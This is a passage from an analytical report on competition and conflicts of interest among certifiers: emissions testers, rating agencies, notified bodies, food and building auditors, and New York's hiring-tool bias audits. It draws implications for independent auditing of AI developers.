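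Stations with many neighbours might test better cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared cars of the same make and model, and adjusted for age, mileage, area and the year of the test. This raised the estimate from 0.072 to 0.089 points. They then looked at cases in which a station had less reason or less opportunity to be lenient.

Some 442 stations belonged to cities, universities and utilities and tested only their own vehicles, so they had no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbouring station rather than rising, which is evidence against the idea that nearby stations simply learn tricks from each other. But this change is much larger than the main effect, so fleets in crowded areas may differ in ways that the adjustments missed.

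Comparing older and newer cars provides better evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the computer's stored codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two self-checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one, so cheating was easier with the older cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones. Tightening the test procedure modestly may therefore have removed most of the effect of competition. But the older cars also failed more often, which gave lenient stations more failures to turn into passes.

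Rivals also made no measurable difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to change stations.

Bennett and colleagues concluded that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but their figures show new stations being more lenient than established ones only when they have at least five rivals within two blocks. The average number of rivals was 1.6. With no rivals that close, a station in its first year had a pass rate 0.96 percentage points lower than an established one. The pass rate rose with each rival, by 0.29 points for new stations and 0.07 for established ones.

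Because stations choose their locations, Bennett and colleagues did not regard their results as definitive proof of causation. Leniency is still the most plausible explanation, since the effect appears where cheating is easy and disappears where customers are unlikely to leave. The effect also persisted even though the state supervised stations. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

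The fixed price probably leads stations to compete on leniency, but the data can't confirm this because no station was free to set its own price. If they had been, they might just have competed on price as well as leniency. A fixed fee was less likely to encourage leniency in Gujarat, where plants no longer chose their auditors.

### A third agency in the corporate bond market

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers and their bonds by the risk of default. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and investors can use it for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the American market for corporate bonds. Fitch's share of the ratings in a typical industry then grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

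Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) measured competition by Fitch's share of the bond ratings in each industry and year. They examined what happened to the ratings that the two older agencies issued between 1995 and 2006.

Those ratings rose as Fitch's share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in its share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five, or about one in nine after further adjustments for each firm's finances and other fixed characteristics. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

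The ratings also became less informative. The link between a bond's rating and the return that investors demanded was about a third weaker at high levels of competition than at low levels. Firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with safer, "investment-grade" ratings where Fitch had 13 per cent of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had 31 per cent. The difference is large, but it rests on 186 defaults, only 40 of them by investment-grade firms. When Becker and Milbourn used the full rating scale instead of two broad groups, the corresponding ratio for two common grades fell from 2.4 to 1.5.

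Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, since Moody's and S&P rate almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring, which is the mechanism in Strausz's model of certifiers. They also checked whether Fitch had expanded mainly in booming industries or in those where default was harder to predict, and found no sign of either.

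The bond study's result is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), controlling for unobserved differences between industries, and found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. The bond study is therefore weaker evidence of a race than the emissions study, where the data showed traces of the cheating method itself.

The identity of the new competitor may matter too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS's own ratings seem to have been fairly lenient. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

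### A stricter newcomer in insurance

Insurance companies also buy ratings to show customers that they will be able to pay claims. For decades nearly all of these ratings came from one agency, A.M. Best. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) studies what followed among American property and liability insurers up to 2000.

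Doherty and colleagues used financial accounts and records of failed insurers to estimate each company's risk of failing within a year. From 1989 to 1998, the average risk was 56 per cent lower among insurers with an S&P rating than among those with an A.M. Best rating. The average grades from the two agencies were very similar, so an insurer had to be considerably safer to get a given grade from S&P. When both agencies rated the same insurer, they agreed in 57.7 per cent of cases, while S&P gave the lower grade in 38.3 per cent and the higher one in 4.0 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for insurers' choice of whether to seek a second rating, S&P's standards were 0.43 grades stricter, on a scale of four broad grades.

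The safest insurers within each A.M. Best grade had a reason to pay for a second rating from a stricter agency. Best's grades were broad, so these insurers looked no better than others with the same grade, and the second rating let them stand out. This is close to Lizzeri's theoretical result on competing certifiers.

It worked because some customers cared about the ratings. Brokers who arranged insurance for companies often refused to recommend insurers that A.M. Best had rated below A−. Insurers that sold mainly to households were less likely to buy an S&P rating, probably because state guarantee funds protect those customers if an insurer fails. No law required insurers to have a rating, so they would have had little reason to buy one that nobody believed.

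The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Doherty and colleagues measured how strict the newcomer was, whereas Becker and Milbourn measured how the established agencies responded. There is some evidence that A.M. Best responded well. In 1992 it split two of its grades into finer ones, which gave customers more information, though Doherty and colleagues did not consider this evidence conclusive. Basten and Kartasheva's *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (2025) found that A.M. Best assesses insurers' exposure to natural disasters more stringently than American insurance regulators do. A private checker can therefore be stricter than the state even when it depends on fees from the companies it rates.

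Ratings also partly determine how much capital regulators require insurers to hold, so a high rating on an investment saves an insurer money even if the rating is wrong. Gilmore (2025), in *Insurers and private credit*, reported criticism that smaller agencies may be understating the risk of the private loans that insurers own. This is a concern rather than a measured result, but it arises where a rating helps the buyer satisfy a rule.

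### Raters that investors pay

Egan-Jones, a smaller rating agency, charges investors instead of borrowers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of the same firms before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the paper (2014), the data covered 588 firms between 1999 and 2011. S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, and share or bond prices reacted more strongly when S&P downgraded a firm.

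S&P seems to have reacted only where Egan-Jones had given the firm a lower rating. This suggests that S&P was protecting itself against the embarrassment of missing bad news, not simply copying its rival. However, Egan-Jones did not choose firms at random, and it may have started covering some of them just as their risks became easier to see. Xia used three further methods to address this problem, and timing alone would not easily explain a reaction only to lower ratings.

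The rated firms may have become more candid as well. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their firms, but not after S&P did.

Rating agencies paid by investors are not necessarily strict. In pairwise comparisons of four agencies, *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Investors may prefer a wrong rating if, for example, they already own a bond and don't want it downgraded. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research suggesting that investors' preferences are likely to bias such ratings, though scrutiny from a company's investors could counteract the bias.

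The improvement in Xia's study may therefore have come less from how Egan-Jones was paid than from investors having a second rating to compare with the first.

### Which factory auditors report more violations

Large brands use private auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. They examined who paid for the audits and who carried them out, but did not measure competition between auditors.

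Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men. Factories that pay may be better run than others, so a lower count may not mean that auditors missed more violations. But the result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, which avoided this problem through random assignment.

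The findings on training and experience give some support to qualification standards, which had looked weak after the Gujarat results. The two sets of results are compatible, because a trained auditor may notice more faults, but whether the auditor reports them may depend on who is paying. The finding on repeat visits counts against the long assignments that might suit AI evaluators, though a firm could keep the contract and rotate the people on its team.

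### Why the results differ

The four studies of competition differ in who pays, who can judge the result and how errors come to light:

| Market | Who pays | Who can judge the result | When an error comes to light | What went with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The driver, at a fixed price | The state, through occasional audits | Seldom | More passes |
| Corporate bonds, after Fitch expanded | The borrower | Investors, partly from public accounts | On default, often years later | Higher and less accurate ratings, though this is disputed |
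| Insurers, after S&P entered | The insurer | Brokers and business customers | When an insurer fails | A stricter scale from the newcomer |
| Corporate bonds, after Egan-Jones began coverage | Investors | Investors, by comparing two ratings | Possibly when the two ratings differ | More responsive ratings from S&P |

The client's reason for wanting the result seems to matter more than who paid for it. Borrowers and insurers both paid for their own ratings, but competition coincided with inflated grades for borrowers and a stricter scale for insurers, so payment alone can't explain the differences. Drivers needed a pass to satisfy the state, and a thorough test gave them no added benefit. Insurers wanted to persuade customers who could refuse to buy. Corporate borrowers fell in between, because investors wanted accurate ratings but many investment rules rewarded a high grade regardless of its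 accuracy.

This explanation fits all four cases, but the markets differ in too many other ways for this to be a proper test. The number of competitors could also matter, because a second opinion may add more information than a third. Insurance went from one agency to two, and corporate bonds from two to three.

### How AI checks compare

The Illinois audit resembles an emissions test, because the client needs it to satisfy the law and chooses who does it. Unlike New York's drivers, developers can also negotiate the fee, so auditors could compete on both price and leniency.

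Large business customers could push for stricter evaluations, as insurance brokers did, but only if they knew which evaluators were strict. S&P already had a reputation from rating bonds, and insurers failed often enough for researchers to compare its rating scale with A.M. Best's. AI evaluators have no similar record of predictions and outcomes.

How soon errors are discovered depends on the type of fault. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot's safeguards are hard to bypass, thousands of users may prove the report wrong within weeks of release. Competition is therefore less dangerous for checks on everyday failures than for checks on rare, catastrophic risks, where a missed fault can stay hidden much longer.

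Xia's study suggests a remedy that would still let developers choose their own auditors. Insurers, large customers or a government institute could pay a second evaluator to assess the same model and publish the result. The developer's evaluator would then have a reason not to look lenient by comparison. Both evaluators would have to report on a common scale, and the second would need adequate access. Rating agencies can assess many borrowers from public accounts, but AI developers control much of the information and access that a thorough evaluation requires.

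Researchers are unlikely to detect a race to the bottom among frontier AI auditors with statistics like these. The effect in New York was less than a tenth of a percentage point per rival, and measuring it that precisely took 28 million tests. The Illinois law may produce about a dozen audits a year, and the systems change between audits, so even a large decline in audit quality could go unnoticed.

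## Certification failures in other markets

Large datasets can show that checkers became more lenient, but they seldom show what an individual checker saw and chose to ignore. Investigators can find that out after a disaster, because they can demand the checker's files and question its staff. Their findings show how a check can fail but not how often, since nobody investigates a certificate that turned out to be right. Three well-documented failures involved breast implants, food and the cladding on tall buildings. In all three, the company being checked paid the checker, and at least two of the checkers had already met a qualification standard.

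### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in Europe and Latin America. A 1993 EU directive required a notified body to approve PIP's quality system and, from 2004, the design of its implants. Manufacturers could choose which body to apply to, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved its quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

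From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The fraud lasted until March 2010, when French inspectors visited the factory after an unusual number of implants had ruptured. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) reports that up to 400,000 women had received PIP implants. The medical harm is less clear, since the EU's scientific committee found in 2014 that there was no convincing reason to remove intact implants.

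The directive set a qualification standard for notified bodies, which had to be independent, carry liability insurance and employ scientists with enough experience to assess the devices. Each assessment team needed at least one member who had assessed the technology before. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined.

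French investigators found that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department from November 2004, which makes the failure harder to excuse. PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from its computer records but did not falsify the entries for the approved gel. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) recounts that these entries showed a sharp fall from 2002 and no purchases in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 implants. To discover the fraud, an auditor only had to compare purchases with production or ask the supplier how much gel it had delivered. A surprise visit would also have worked, because PIP's staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

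TÜV Rheinland replied in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP had deceived it with extensive documentation and that its own role was to verify procedures, not to test products. The criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of the fraud. In the civil case, it also argued that matching gel to implants was complicated because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant and might have used old stock. That is a fair point about small discrepancies, but the company should have asked about a year without any purchases.

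An AI auditor who receives a file of test reports can similarly either confirm that the file is complete or compare it with the computer logs of the tests the developer ran.

### The Schmitt ruling and the French judgments

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all steps necessary to meet their obligations. National law would determine when patients could claim damages.

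The Court reasoned that notified bodies needed some discretion because they had to meet strict requirements on independence and expertise. It thus treated the qualification standard as a reason to prescribe less of the checker's work. The resulting duty also has a weakness, because a body that examines little is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to examine more.

French courts took a decade to settle whether TÜV Rheinland was at fault. A lower court found it liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, later overturned that decision.

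In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled against the company in a case with 13,456 accepted claimants. It confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 to each of them for anxiety, about €40 million in total (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected claims from another 6,205 women whose documents did not prove they had the certified model. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) applied the Schmitt ruling in a separate case three months later.

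In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. It held that the mismatch between gel and implants was itself evidence of a problem, so the auditors should have made a surprise visit. The court sent the question of damages back to a lower court, because the appeal court had blamed the company for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began.

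A second judgment from the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), describes conduct closer to leniency. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary found large and repeated departures from the approved procedures for sterilising implants and handling complaints, but they played these down and recommended that PIP keep its certificate, as their relationship with the company grew closer.

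Neither judgment found that TÜV Rheinland won the contract by being lenient, so the case is not evidence of a race to the bottom. A rival might have done no better, since the European Commission reported that the rule among notified bodies had always been to announce inspections. The highest court confirmed the company's fault thirteen years after the scandal broke, too late for liability to have much effect on the auditors' behaviour at the time.

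### The price of stricter rules for notified bodies

The EU began to tighten supervision before it changed the law. From February 2013, teams of experts from several countries and the Commission joined national authorities in examining notified bodies. By May 2014 they had covered 22 of the 23 countries that had such bodies. These assessments are better evidence about notified bodies in general than the PIP case, because they did not start from a known disaster.

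Every body examined fell short of the requirements in at least five ways, and in about half of the countries the body had major failings. Common problems included missing evidence of staff qualifications and superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evidence. Of 22 bodies assessed in the first year, only five had made any surprise visits, although 14 of the others had written the right to make them into their contracts or certificates. All these bodies were officially designated, so poor enforcement of the existing qualification standard was part of the problem.

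In September 2013 the Commission recommended that notified bodies make random surprise visits and check samples from production. Where a manufacturer might substitute a raw material, they should also compare the quantity of that material it bought with the quantity of finished products, which would have exposed PIP. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required surprise visits at least once every five years and made every notified body reapply for designation under stricter rules.

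The number of notified bodies had already started to fall before 2017. The European Commission (2012) counted around 80 in Europe. Clinica's *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015) reported a drop from 73 to 63 in a single year among bodies working under the main device directive. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives the later figures:

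| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies under the new Regulation, January 2023 | 36 |
| Applications from other bodies still in progress | 26 |
| Average time to designate a body, as of December 2021 | 842 days |
| Manufacturers' applications for new certificates, by October 2022 | 8,120 |
| New certificates issued by then | 1,990 |
| Old certificates due to expire from January 2023 to May 2024 | 21,376 |

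At their late-2022 pace, the certifying bodies would have issued about 7,000 new certificates by May 2024, when the last of the 21,376 old ones were due to expire. The Commission warned that patients might face device shortages. The EU then postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, according to ACRP's *EU Adopts New Approach to Medical Device Regulation Deadlines* (2023).

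These figures are the best evidence that raising standards for checkers has drawbacks. They also show that a shortage of checkers can weaken the standards themselves. In December 2022, the Commission postponed the first full reassessment of the bodies that national authorities had designated under the stricter rules, partly to free capacity. Three years later it proposed time limits for the assessments these bodies carry out, as RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports. Manufacturers would welcome faster decisions, but an understaffed body could meet a deadline by doing less work.

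Stricter designation caused only part of the delay. The Commission also blamed the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and manufacturers who were not ready for the new requirements. Comparing 80 bodies with 36 exaggerates the loss, because many applicants were still waiting. Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR* later reported an expected rise to 43. Some of the bodies that left may have been the weak ones the reform was supposed to remove.

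The benefits are much harder to measure. In June 2014, WiredGov's *Restoring confidence in medical devices* noted that there was no reliable information on the number of surprise visits or their effects. The Regulation did not require anyone to measure how many faults each body misses, so nobody can say how much the delays have improved safety.

Notified bodies for AI would face only part of this problem, because they have no old certificates about to expire. But if designating them also takes more than two years, authorities would have to start well before the AI Act's checks become compulsory.

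### High scores for a peanut plant and a melon farm

In American food safety, the demand for checks came mainly from large food companies and retailers, which wanted their suppliers to pass a private audit. The supplier usually hired and paid the auditor. No federal law set a minimum standard for the auditors in the two cases that follow.

Kellogg, the cereal company, bought peanut paste from the Peanut Corporation of America and relied on audits by the American Institute of Baking. In March 2008 an auditor from the institute rated the peanut company's plant in Georgia "superior", its top grade. The New York Times reported a year later that the plant knew he was coming and that he had less than a day to inspect it. He specialised in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella. The audit did not require him to test for it.

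Salmonella from the company's products made more than 700 people ill in 2008 and 2009 and may have contributed to nine deaths. Federal inspectors found that the company's own tests had detected salmonella 12 times in the two years before the recall. The company had also sent customers false test certificates, so even a good auditor might have struggled to learn the truth from its files.

Nestlé sent its own inspectors to Peanut Corporation of America's plants in 2002 and 2006 and rejected the company as a supplier both times. The inspectors worked for the buyer and had no reason to please the plants. Kellogg also had a lot to lose (the recall cost it about $70 million), but it relied on an audit whose quality it could not easily judge. This resembles the economic models in which a buyer who wants a thorough check ends up with a superficial one.

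The second case began on 25 July 2011, when an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100. The farm had hired PrimusLabs for the audit, and PrimusLabs subcontracted it. Within about a week, people began falling ill with listeria from the farm's cantaloupes, in an outbreak that killed 33.

The auditor noted on the first page of his report that the farm added no disinfectant to its washing water, which was one of the main dangers, but he deducted no points for it. Staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who investigated the outbreak, found that the audit measured the farm against legal requirements and ordinary industry practice. Federal guidance recommended disinfectant but was not binding, so farms lost no points for ignoring it.

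A more skilled auditor using the same score sheet might therefore have given the same result. The case supports setting requirements for the product being checked as well as for the checker. An auditor in Illinois who checks an AI developer against the developer's own framework could face the same limit.

A major food safety law came into force in January 2011, between the peanut and listeria outbreaks. Under it, the Food and Drug Administration created a voluntary scheme to accredit auditors of foreign food suppliers. Accredited auditors must make unannounced visits and tell the agency about serious risks to public health. The scheme does not cover private audits of American farms, such as the Jensen Farms audit.

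### Cladding certificates and building inspectors in Britain

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. It spread through cladding panels that builders had added during a refurbishment. The panels had a flammable plastic core. English building regulations required the outer walls of a tall building to resist the spread of fire adequately. They did not require a certificate for each product, but architects and building inspectors often relied on certificates.

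In 2008, the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier that manufacturers paid, issued a certificate indicating that the panels later used on Grenfell Tower met a recognised fire classification. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had test results showing that the panels performed far worse when folded into "cassettes", the form used on the tower. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded in its final report in September 2024 that Arconic had deliberately concealed this danger.

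The inquiry blamed the certification board rather than treating it as just another victim. It cited the board's incompetence, its failure to follow its own procedures and its willingness to accommodate customers. The board had not managed the conflict between attracting clients and examining their products rigorously.

The board also held accreditation from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national body that assesses certifiers. The inquiry criticised the service too, saying its assessments lacked rigour and it trusted the organisations it assessed too readily. As with the European notified bodies, the checker had the required status even though its supervisor had not established how well it did its checks.

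Building inspectors were supposed to provide a separate safeguard. Since the 1980s, developers in England had been able to choose between the local council and private "approved inspectors", which competed for developers' fees. The inquiry found that private inspectors' commercial interest in keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public. Councils faced a similar conflict because they could lose work to private inspectors. The inquiry also found that the National House Building Council, a large private inspector, had been unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings.

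This is closer to certifiers competing on leniency than anything in the PIP judgments, but it does not explain all the failures at Grenfell. The local council inspected the refurbishment itself, and the inquiry attributed the council's failure partly to an overworked and inadequately trained officer. The findings about competition come from evidence about the wider industry and do not measure how often inspectors approved unsafe work to keep a client.

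Parliament had already changed the rules before the inquiry reported. Since October 2023, a public regulator has overseen inspections of high-rise housing in England, and developers can no longer choose their inspector. Individual inspectors must also register and show that they are competent. Developers of most other buildings can still choose their inspector, and the inquiry recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should inspect buildings.

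The inquiry also recommended that a single construction regulator take over product certification. The government declined that part of the recommendation in 2025, arguing that a regulator that issued certificates would have to police its own decisions.

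## Audits produced under laws already in force

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws require auditors to be independent, but only the EU's requires them to have expertise.

### The duty in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules.

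DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment". Auditors are disqualified if they helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. Someone who left the vendor a month before the audit can still qualify if they never worked on the tool. The rule requires no training, experience or licence. One public commenter on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* suggested that the city regulate auditors too, but the final rule has no such provision.

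The auditor's client can be the software vendor instead of the employer. In the rule's example, an employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. The vendor has even more to gain from a good result than the employer does, because it can show the same audit to every customer.

The main measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group selected and divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. The auditor must calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

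Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, although American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination (the four-fifths rule). In another example from the law's implementing rule, an audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit" finds a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Nothing in the law would stop the employer from publishing that figure and continuing to use the software.

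The median can also hide an important difference between groups. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. The rule would not require an auditor to report this.

The rule also does not specify what the auditor should examine. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) pointed out that an audit could cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process around it, or part of that process.

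### What employers published

The most complete study of these audits is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025), by six researchers, two of them at the American Civil Liberties Union. They searched for every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had made public between July 2023 and early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit.

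Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, had published an audit. More than 98 per cent of them use software to manage job applications. That software often, but not always, includes automated ranking, and some of the companies may do little hiring in New York, so the gap between these figures overstates how many are breaking the law.

The contents of the reports varied widely:

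| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits missing the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no identifiable date when the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| Audits with no identifiable job | 62% |
| Reports using data from real applicants | 75% |
| Reports using test data | 16% |

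An impact ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the auditor is supposed to compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues traced most of these cases to different readings of which groups could serve as the comparison. There can be a good reason to leave out a group of five people, but choosing a comparison group with a lower selection rate always raises the other groups' ratios. If three groups have selection rates of 60, 50 and 40 per cent, the lowest ratio is 0.67 when the auditor follows the rule and 0.8 when the middle group is the comparison.

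The rule allows test data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores did not measure how the tool treats people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

Real data can be uninformative too. The rule lets auditors pool data from several employers, and it lets an employer that has never used a tool rely entirely on other companies' results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports of DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue's hiring tools, and the reports seemed to contain some of the same underlying results. A job applicant therefore cannot tell from the audit on Pfizer's website how the tool treats people who apply to Pfizer.

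Some claims about the results went much further than the evidence. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

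### How missing data could change a result

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios and are only required to report how many there were. In several audits, they outnumbered the applicants whose race or sex was known.

Suppose the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published ratio for women is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected every one, it advanced 45 of 150 women, or 30 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it advanced all 50 instead, the rate for women is about 63 per cent and the ratio rises to 1.27. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

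Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the audits that reported how many applicants were unknown. For 70 per cent of the impact ratios, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. They acknowledged that this is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. Many published ratios are therefore too uncertain to offer much reassurance, though the calculation does not show that the tools discriminate.

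An auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data from the impact ratios, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. In the rule's example, a selection tool chose 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to about 0.90. The exclusion is statistically defensible because one selection can change a small group's ratio this much, but it leaves these applicants with no protection from the audit.

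### Employers who published nothing

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for audits. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law, because it largely leaves employers to decide whether it covers them.

A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could run identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, has not heard of the law, or has an audit it decided not to post. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

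The choice gives employers a reason to publish only good results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day is $547,500 a year for a single violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, and publishing a low ratio might help start one. An employer that sees a bad result could change how it uses the tool, conclude that the law no longer applies and post nothing. The published results would then be better than the results across all tools, even if every auditor were strict.

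Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. This is compatible with the later finding that about half of all audits contain at least one ratio below 0.8, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. A small share of low ratios, spread over many audits, would produce both results.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors, and some feared that the loose wording would let bad actors pick favourable data. Employers had also influenced the city to narrow its definition of a covered tool while it was writing the rules. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites Groves and colleagues' count of only 19 published audits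 in the law's first six months.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

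*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, one of the leading auditors under the law, and DCI stands to gain business from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's total does not separate faults in auditors' work from employers' failures to post it properly, so it mainly measures how well the city checked.

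The department had a workbook for its investigations and could ask the city's technology office for help, but it used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the law. It depended mainly on complaints, and job seekers had trouble making them. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

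A complaint system is a weak way to find bad audits, even if callers can get through. An applicant may notice that an employer has posted no audit, but few applicants could tell that an auditor had chosen the wrong comparison group or used invented scores.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had to rely on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely, monitor the yearly deadline and make more use of outside technical expertise. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

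WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as more money, more staff and a research division for complex investigations. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools in case the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. These changes make penalties more likely, but they are still preparations. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in mid-2025, and Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found such actions rare, with little documentation.

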